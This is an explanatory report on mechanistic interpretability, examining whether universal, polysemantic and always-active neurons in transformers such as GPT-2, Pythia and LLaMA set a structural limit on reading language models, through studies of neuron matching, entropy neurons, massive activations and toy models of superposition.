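# Do universal and shared neurons set a structural limit on reading language models?

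## In what senses can a neuron be universal or shared?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and most of their rivals are transformers, a 2017 design that stacks many layers of the same form. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the model's numerical weights, and nobody specifies what each one is for. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by explaining a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts.

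Some neurons recur in models that researchers train from different random starting points, and many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Together, these findings have fed a pessimistic argument that the transformer architecture always produces units that mix unrelated things, so nobody will ever be able to read a transformer. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "universal" and "shared" mean.

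### What a neuron computes

A transformer keeps one vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. The length of this vector is the model's width. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take the vector as input and add their output back onto it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, expresses the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the input token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

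A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. For a residual-stream vector x it computes a single number, its activation:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The input weights w form a vector with as many entries as x, so the product w · x is large when x and w point in similar directions. The bias b shifts the result up or down. The function σ is the nonlinearity. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant called GeLU. The block then multiplies a by a second learned vector v, the neuron's output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. The block's full output is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … over all its neurons, plus a constant vector.

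A toy neuron with w = (1, 1, 2) and b = −1 receives the input x = (2, −1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the bias gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the block adds one copy of v. With b = −3, the same input gives −1, ReLU returns zero, and the neuron contributes nothing. A strongly negative bias therefore makes a neuron selective.

Given this formula, one can study what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that produce large activations, or by examining how v affects later computation, for instance which next tokens it makes more likely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) do both in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Using weights alone, they identified a neuron that lowers the probability of any whole number between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text is mostly a year.

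Many newer models use a gated MLP instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of SwiGLU, the variant in Meta's Llama 3. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, g and u, and multiplies what they produce:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is another smoothed ReLU, so the first factor works roughly like a valve. When it is near zero, the neuron is off, whatever the second factor is. An ungated ReLU neuron is either off or positive, but the second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text, where the block adds v, and strongly negative on another, where the block subtracts it. Since the two signs can go with different inputs, some recent work describes them separately, as two neuron poles. This choice affects the statistics, because a neuron with one role at each pole counts as mixing two roles if the unit is the neuron, but not if the unit is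 the pole.

### Why the neuron axes are special

Rotating the axes gives the same vector different coordinates, so it is reasonable to ask whether any single coordinate means anything.

In the residual stream nothing in the design makes it so. The blocks take information out of the stream through products like w · x and put information in by adding vectors. Rotate x, rotate every weight vector that touches the stream along with it, and all the products come out the same, as do the model's predictions. What used to be coordinate 17 is now spread across hundreds of coordinates, and no behaviour of the model reveals which version was the original. (Transformers also rescale the stream between blocks, which complicates the picture a little; Barez and colleagues note that one can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights.)

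The hidden layer of the MLP is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have the weighted sums (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, and the hidden layer of an MLP has one by construction.

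A privileged basis makes it possible for single neurons to be meaningful, but doesn't guarantee it. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which individual neurons looked no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues ran a related check on language models. They found each neuron's best match in a second model, found its best match again after randomly rotating the second model's neurons, and scored the neuron by how much better the first match was. The difference was small for most neurons but large for a minority, and that minority is hard to explain if the neuron axes are arbitrary.

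A neuron might stand for a feature, which is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. "This passage is about medicine" could be one. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a candidate feature. Its strength must predict whether the property is present, and changing it must change the model's behaviour to match. A feature is often a direction in activation space. If that direction runs along one neuron's axis and no other feature uses the axis, the neuron has a single meaning and is called monosemantic. If the direction runs at an angle to the axes, several neurons each carry part of the feature, and the same neurons may carry parts of other features.

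### Three properties under one phrase

The word "shared" can describe three separate properties of a neuron: several models have it in common, several features have it in common, or it takes part in processing nearly every input.

A neuron is universal if it has a close counterpart, active on the same inputs, in models trained from other random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal in this sense. One of them activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. "Universal" is also used more loosely, and can mean that two models compute the same function, follow the same algorithm or hold the same information. Two models could be alike in all these ways without having any matching neurons.

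A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that seem unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). For language models, the Alignment Forum post cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small model, though these patterns may not be unrelated features. Features that seem unrelated may also turn out to have something in common. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote some of the early work on circuits in vision models, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed V shape that both objects have. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that interventions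 on the neuron affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. This excludes neurons that respond to a concept without affecting behaviour, but it doesn't settle when two concepts count as distinct.

An always-active unit is active, or has an effect, on nearly every input. The position neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are a plausible case, because their activation depends on a token's position in the text, and every token has a position.

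None of these properties implies another. The comma neuron is universal, but it has one function and is inactive on most tokens. The cat-and-car neuron has two functions on the traditional reading, but it is not active on every picture, and a second training run could just as easily have paired cats with something else. A position neuron could be active on every token and still track only one quantity, even if no other model had a counterpart.

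Universal neurons, which recur across models, seem on the whole to mix fewer features than other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues report that they usually have a large negative bias, and so are active less often than other neurons in their layer. Their weighted sums are mostly negative with occasional large positive spikes, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single feature. The weighted sums of the other neurons look roughly like a bell curve. These statistics come from small, older models and do not prove that any given neuron has one meaning, but they give little support to the idea that the same mixed neuron reappears in every model.

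Recurrence alone does not show that the architecture causes a neuron to appear. The models in each comparison had the same architecture and the same training data, so a comma neuron may recur simply because written English uses many commas.

### The argument, premise by premise

A unit or model is "readable" here if a person can state what it does and use that statement to predict its activity and effects. Concluding that models are unreadable because their neurons are mixed requires at least the following steps.

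1. Neurons in transformers respond to unrelated features.
2. The architecture makes this unavoidable.
3. No other unit of analysis restores readability.
4. So nobody can read a transformer.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) presents polysemantic neurons as a logical consequence of superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. It adds that this overlap undermines attempts to break networks into independently meaningful components. But the same passage suggests that superposition might be resolved, and it calls progress on this critical to the goal of understanding whole models. This account supports premise 1 and offers a mechanism that might support premise 2, but it does not support line 4.

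Premise 1 is an empirical claim. The relevant evidence is what the recurring neurons respond to and how many neurons in current language models turn out to be mixed on close inspection. The premise implies very little on its own, since a bad training recipe could have caused the mixing.

The limit is structural only if premise 2 is true. Testing that premise means asking why one neuron comes to respond to unrelated things, whether a transformer's limited width forces this sharing, and whether some way of training makes each neuron respond to only one thing. A single capable transformer with no shared neurons would refute the premise as it stands, but finding shared neurons in a thousand transformers would not establish it, because the sharing might have the same avoidable cause in all of them.

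Premise 3 depends on how well methods that read something other than neurons have worked. The best known are sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If such methods produce units that people can read and use for prediction, then mixed neurons are an inconvenience rather than a structural limit, and the argument fails at this premise.

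Showing that a premise is false defeats the argument for a structural limit, but it does not show that people can read models. GPT-2 medium, tiny by current standards, has 98,304 neurons. Even if each had an accurate one-line description, the list might not amount to an understanding of the model because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a complex behaviour may involve many components interacting over a long stretch of generated text.

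### How strong a conclusion?

People who say that neurons are an obstacle to reading language models often mean something weaker than line 4. They may mean that a model in which every neuron has one job could be built, but would be worse at its task or more expensive for the same quality. This would matter in practice, since developers would have a lasting reason not to build such models. But it would not establish a structural limit, because it implies that clean transformers are possible, which contradicts premise 2.

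Or they may mean that neurons are the wrong unit. Anthropic took this view in 2023, writing that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". This is a stronger claim about neurons than the one about cost, but it is not pessimistic about models. Anthropic made it while explaining why researchers must identify the right components, which makes sense only if premise 3 is false.

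Strictly speaking, the structural limit is the claim that no method can make a transformer readable. No amount of evidence that clean neurons involve trade-offs, or that neurons are poor units of analysis, establishes this claim.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has come close to endorsing the idea of a structural limit. In an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute, which Xataka quotes in Spanish, he said he personally doubted we would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although we might get some interesting clues. He hoped instead that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be made to break down into interpretable parts. The quotation does not include the fundamental reasons, so it is unclear whether he meant superposition or something else, such as complexity. Chris Olah of Anthropic has expressed a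 more limited worry, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Barez and colleagues, by contrast, attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness" and deny that it is inevitable. They argue that the standard design does nothing to hinder a model from packing in extra features, but that researchers can add a constraint that does, for example by forcing most weights or activations to zero. They also stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they describe the present limits of mechanistic analysis as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Their argument doesn't fully refute premise 2, because ordinary transformers might still be unable to avoid superposition if doing so requires a substantially altered architecture. Bengio is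 among the survey's senior advisors, which seems at odds with his 2024 remark, but a survey with more than twenty authors is weak evidence that any one of them has changed his mind.

Cammarata goes furthest and disputes premise 1. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks and that the field, including him, had misread the classic examples of mixing. His preliminary audits of one current model found that about 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In passages reproduced in *I Can See Everything*, by the commentator thezvi, Cammarata labels as "highly speculative" the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects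 that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. Even if Nanda is wrong, someone could accept Cammarata's figures and still share Bengio's doubt that anybody will manage to follow how millions of poles combine.

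## Which neurons recur in every model, and can they be read?

If the architecture imposed the same mixed neurons on every model, they would be among the neurons that recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues instead expected these recurring, or universal, neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. If so, counting them might give a rough idea of how many neurons in a model mean something on their own.

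### Matching neurons across models

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared neurons across five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models. Within each size, the models differed only in their random seed. Matches are easiest to find between such similar models, so the result is a rough upper limit on matches between models that differ in more than the seed. The paper also ran the comparison on Pythia-160M, a small model from another openly released family.

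Gurnee and colleagues ran every model on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron in the first model and every neuron in the second. This correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. For each neuron in the first model, they kept the highest value.

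With tens of thousands of candidates, the highest value will be well above zero even if the neuron axes mean nothing, which is why they compared it with the best match after a random rotation. The score of a neuron is its excess correlation:

excess = average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among rotated ones)

For instance, if a neuron's best matches average 0.85 before rotation and 0.30 after it, its excess is 0.55. A neuron with averages of 0.60 and 0.45 has an excess of only 0.15, even though 0.60 looks fairly high by itself.

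Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they concede is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were universal by this definition, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was also about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

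The share of neurons that pass depends heavily on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up which appears to use the same five GPT-2 small models, found that late in training 11.3 per cent of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7 per cent at 0.5 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6. The "1 to 5 per cent" is therefore best read as "a small minority".

### What the matched neurons do

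Universal neurons are active less often than their neighbours and tend to have large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably improves the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Rare spikes in their weighted sums give universal neurons a far higher skew (a measure of lopsidedness) and kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values) than other neurons, which usually have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3.

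To find out what the neurons respond to, the team inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test checks whether a token has a certain property, such as containing a digit, and the score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the property explains. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few families.

| Family | What makes the neuron active |
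|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word. The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it. Universal examples exist for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is |
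| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar grammatical properties |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical writing, places in Canada or text that is not in English |

In the later layers, looking at what a neuron writes is more informative. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, approximates the neuron's direct effect on each possible next token. Nearly all the universal neurons in these layers did one of three things. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, suppression neurons lower them, and partition neurons raise one part of the vocabulary while lowering the rest. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become common after the halfway point, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the very end.

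A list of top-activating texts can be misleading, especially for suppression neurons. A neuron that suppresses years is much more active when the next token is a year, so anyone who saw only the texts would reasonably conclude that it predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and weaken a prediction that other neurons have made too strong.

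The statistics of universal neurons are what one would expect if each neuron had a single meaning, and many of them have a short, clear description. But the team did not directly compare the monosemanticity of universal and other neurons, and highly correlated neurons could still have minor roles that they don't share. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 share 64 per cent of their variance, so more than a third of what each one does could be its own.

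Gurnee and colleagues raise a version of this worry. They found many near-duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker that opens a text, and were puzzled that a model would use so many neurons for one feature. One of their explanations is that the duplicates share a common feature, but each also responds to a different set of rarer ones. Very few were duplicates in their weights, which fits this explanation but fits equally well with the idea that the model averages several imperfect detectors. The results are fairly good evidence that these neurons have one dominant job, but they don't prove that the neurons have no other.

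### How they form, and whether the model needs them

Nandan and colleagues repeated the matching on 5 million tokens with their five GPT-2 small models at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 to 5.6 to 5.7 per cent, so most of these neurons became universal early in training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. In the last two layers the figure was above 90 per cent, and it was lowest in the middle layers.

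The study then removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with the first layer contributing far more than its share. That fits with the large weights. The other reported result is harder to believe: removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95 per cent of the total, changed very little. If this is right, the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small could run on a twentieth of their neurons, and the paper does not explain why training would keep the rest. I would want a replication before relying on it. The models are also small and all from one family, and the study looks at single neurons, not the circuits they belong to.

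### Units that act on any text

Some neurons adjust the model's computation rather than detecting anything about the text's subject. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to motor neurons.

While looking through the neurons with the largest weights, they noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had almost no direct effect on any token's score. This is odd, because a last-layer neuron has nothing left to influence except the scores. They called it an entropy neuron, entropy being a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism:

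1. After the last block, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream and divides the result by its standard deviation.
2. The unembedding matrix turns this rescaled vector into scores. The larger the gaps between the scores, the more confident the prediction.
3. The matrix nearly ignores a few directions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, there are about a dozen.
4. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into these directions. This barely touches the scores directly, but it increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number. The scores shrink together and the prediction becomes less confident.

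Suppose, as a simplified example, that the stream is (4, 3, 0), normalisation divides it by its length, and the scores of two tokens are ten times the first two coordinates of the result. The third coordinate affects the scores only through the length. The length is 5, so the scores are 8 and 6, and the first token gets a probability of 88 per cent. If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 13, the scores fall to about 3.1 and 2.3, and the first token's probability drops to 68 per cent, which is still the higher of the two.

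To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed, then repeated this with the LayerNorm divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

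One of these neurons in GPT-2 small seems to limit the model's confidence. When a passage repeats, the model assigns very high probability to what comes next, and the neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron at its average activation from before the repeat cut the entropy of the predictions during the repeat by up to 70 per cent.

Token-frequency neurons adjust confidence in a different way. When a model is unsure, its predictions drift towards the frequencies of tokens in its training data. Stolfo and colleagues computed the direction in score space that corresponds to those frequencies. They then blocked changes along that direction and looked for neurons whose effect on the loss shrank. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the predictions closer to the true token frequencies because the model over-predicts common tokens.

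Other neurons switch attention heads off. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and the shares must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. It can instead attend to the marker at the start of the text, which contributes very little. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector copied from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Some neurons write a direction into the residual stream that makes a later head attend to the marker. Which neuron could do this to which head can be identified from the weights alone. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this effect for several pairs by deleting the neuron's contribution to the head's input, after which the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

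The residual stream also has unusual coordinates, which are not MLP neurons. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values in LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the rest. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600 in a typical hidden state whose median magnitude is 0.2, and it hardly varies between texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the whole vector at such a token keeps nearly the same direction whatever the input.

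Setting just four of these values to zero wrecked LLaMA2-7B. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their averages instead left it at 69 per cent. So the model depends on the values being there, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as constants. They draw attention to a few tokens, which then add nearly the same vector everywhere. (The contrast between zero and average is also a reason for care with Nandan and colleagues' ablations, which used zero. Some of the damage may come from losing a constant and not from losing information.)

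Outlier dimensions, a separate phenomenon, are coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models, out of several thousand coordinates. In Pythia-12B, zeroing the 36 outliers reduced next-token accuracy from 43 to 34 per cent, while zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. With only the outliers left, the model mostly predicted very common words such as "the" and "a". In most of the models, then, these dimensions make frequent words more likely, and the other coordinates can counteract this when a rarer word fits. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, removing the outliers hardly mattered, and in a third model it had different effects.

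None of these functions would be easy to guess from top-activating text. An entropy neuron can be active in passages with no common subject, so a reader might well label it polysemantic. Stolfo and colleagues point out that the standard method of estimating a neuron's direct effect on the scores also misses entropy neurons, because it leaves out changes in the LayerNorm scale. The functions are still clear from the weights and the interventions.

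Gurnee and colleagues found that the MLP neurons that activate most often are not universal and are mostly in the first quarter of the network. Almost all of them have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they seem to subtract some of what they detect. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand.

### The neurons without a match

Between 95 and 99 per cent of the neurons in these small models had no close counterpart. This could mean that each model learns different features, or that the models learn the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons.

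The second possibility can greatly lower the correlation between neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider two networks with the same set of mutually uncorrelated features. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and its best match in the other carries that feature and two more in equal parts, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the match carries n features in equal parts, the correlation is 1/√n. Both networks might instead put two features in each neuron, with one pairing feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairing 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Each neuron then shares one of its two features with its best match, and the correlation is 0.5. Few of these neurons would pass a strict test, even though the networks differ only in how they combine features.

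Longon and colleagues checked that this happens by training pairs of toy networks from different seeds to represent up to 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both networks in a pair had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network was below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the directions it found. With 16 or 32 neurons, these directions matched much better than the neurons had. With 8 neurons they matched worse, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

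In full-sized image models, the learned directions also mostly matched better than neurons. They did so at both depths tested in a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, an older type of image network, but they matched worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so Longon and colleagues cannot rule out that the autoencoders created some of the similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) gives formulas showing that several other standard measures of similarity also come out too low when two systems hold the same features in different arrangements.

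There is less evidence for language models. Nandan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Lan and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on different language models and found significant alignment between the features. That supports the packing explanation. But even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, so an imperfect match between models is hard to interpret.

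Some of the differences are probably real. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Predictions became similar early in training and then moved apart, and only in the larger models did they later become similar again. Two small models with different predictions cannot have identical internals, and most neuron matching has been done on small models. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions agree more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. Neurons that track commas and common words would plausibly recur more readily than neurons for obscure subjects.

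A neuron without a match may still respond to a single feature, one that the other models happen to spread over several neurons. Cammarata's preliminary audits suggest that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in one current model have one main job. If that is right, a great many neurons must have roughly one main job and no match, unless universal neurons are far more common in that model than in GPT-2.

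### Larger models and other families

GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, so Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the share falls as models grow, but they did not answer the question. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using models of up to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families.

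Two neurons in different models count as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match over about 10 million tokens. A pair does not have to reach any minimum correlation, so the counts are not comparable with the 1 to 5 per cent. But the paired models come from different families and differ in architecture and training data, which is a harder test than changing only the random seed.

The number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no trend, so the matching procedure alone does not produce the pattern.

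As the share falls, the Rosetta neurons become more selective. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how far each neuron's output weights concentrate on a small set of vocabulary tokens. On average, this concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. Larger models also had more of their Rosetta neurons specialised in material such as code and mathematics, even though all the Pythia models saw the same data. For image models, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether a neuron's top 20 images shared one coherent visual feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

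A low score on the vocabulary measure is weak evidence of mixing, because high scores go to neurons that promote or suppress a few tokens. A partition neuron shifts most of the vocabulary, so it would not score highly even if its job were clear. Many neurons in early layers act mainly through later layers, so they may score low too. Dravid and colleagues call their measures proxies that show relative trends.

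They also offer a mathematical account of the trend. Suppose the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), for some β greater than 1. A network with N neurons has a limited capacity, proportional to N, for giving features clean neurons of their own, and making an already clean feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best allocation isolates the most important features, up to a rank that grows as N^(1/β), and leaves the rest in superposition. Neurons match across networks when the same feature dominates them, while mixtures of features vary from network to network and don't match. As N grows, more features are isolated and those already isolated become cleaner. The observed exponents correspond to a β between roughly 1.4 and 2.

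This explanation fits the data well, but it assumes that there are more features than neurons, so it cannot serve as evidence that the unmatched neurons are mixed. Dravid and colleagues also have not derived the allocation from how training works.

Their most concrete test used a single Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They found the neuron using the Pile, then used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a separate collection of code in several languages. The selection nearly matched the true JavaScript subset, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 accounts for both missed items and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). A non-Rosetta neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. Training another model on the code selected with the Rosetta neuron worked almost as well as training it on the correctly labelled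 code.

### Does recurrence help or hurt?

A unit is readable if its description predicts both its activity and its effects. The description of the JavaScript neuron predicts its activity on fresh data, though this is one hand-picked example. The entropy neurons nearly meet the requirement on effects, since their weights predicted what would happen when Stolfo and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisor fixed. Recurrence is therefore evidence that a neuron is readable. It also helps researchers find promising neurons without deciding in advance what to look for.

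The evidence is much less encouraging for reading the model as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues took the small number of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. If the trend Dravid and colleagues found continues, reading only the recurring neurons would cover a smaller fraction of each larger model.

But neither finding shows that the architecture makes mixing unavoidable. The architecture could force superposition on every transformer while the particular mixtures varied with the seed, and the universal neurons would then look clean, much as they do. We would see the same thing if mixing came from the usual training recipe and a different recipe could prevent it. Matching neurons between models cannot distinguish these possibilities, because all the models compared were trained in the usual way.

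Massive activations are a better guide here, since Sun and colleagues did change the architecture. They trained a small GPT-2 in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value, so the head could put its attention there instead of on a real token. With this small change, the massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard one. The standard design had therefore encouraged a strange internal unit that recurs across many models, but researchers could still say what it was for.

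## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things?

Nobody has explained polysemantic neurons as convincingly as Sun and colleagues explained massive activations. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though many people use the two terms interchangeably. Several rival hypotheses don't involve a shortage of neurons. If they account for most of the mixing, premise 2 (that the architecture makes mixing unavoidable) loses its best-known support.

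### Superposition

A language model could make use of an enormous number of features, and most of them are absent from most text. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether this rarity lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. They built a small network that receives n feature values, compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover the original values:

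h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has its own column of W, written Wᵢ, which is its direction in the compressed vector h. The product Wᵢ · h is the feature's readout. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

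The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can share the dimension by setting W = (1, −1), so that feature 1 raises h and feature 2 lowers it. Without the ReLU, sharing is worse than dropping feature 2. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the readouts are 1 and −1, so the readout for feature 2 is off by 1. The same happens to feature 1 when only feature 2 is on, so sharing causes two errors where dropping feature 2 would cause one. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both features are recovered exactly as long as they are never on together. If both are on at full strength, h is 0 and so are both readouts.

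Whether sharing a neuron reduces the loss therefore depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose they are equally important and each is on, independently, in a share p of inputs. If the network drops feature 2, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, and the expected loss is the variance, p/3 − p²/4. If the features share a neuron, errors arise only when both are on. Each reconstruction is then too low by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected loss of p²/3. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 16 per cent.

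Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance for this case. They found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network does not learn the extra feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. A larger experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always on, the network stored the five most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored the less important ones in opposite pairs, and eventually every feature overlapped with others.

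Even in toy models, the amount of superposition depends on training settings as well as width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used similar toy models with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The models represented more frequent features better, and the number of features they stored depended on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights during training.

### Five features in two dimensions

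Elhage and colleagues found that a network with only two dimensions for five features of varying importance arranged them differently depending on how sparse they were. When the features were always on, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

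When five directions of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. The last column of the table shows the output if every feature has a bias of −0.309.

| Features on | Readouts for features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
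| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference. They also reduce feature 1 to 0.691, but longer directions can make up for this at full strength. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of about −0.447, a single feature at full strength comes out at almost 1, but one at half strength comes out at about 0.28 instead of 0.5.

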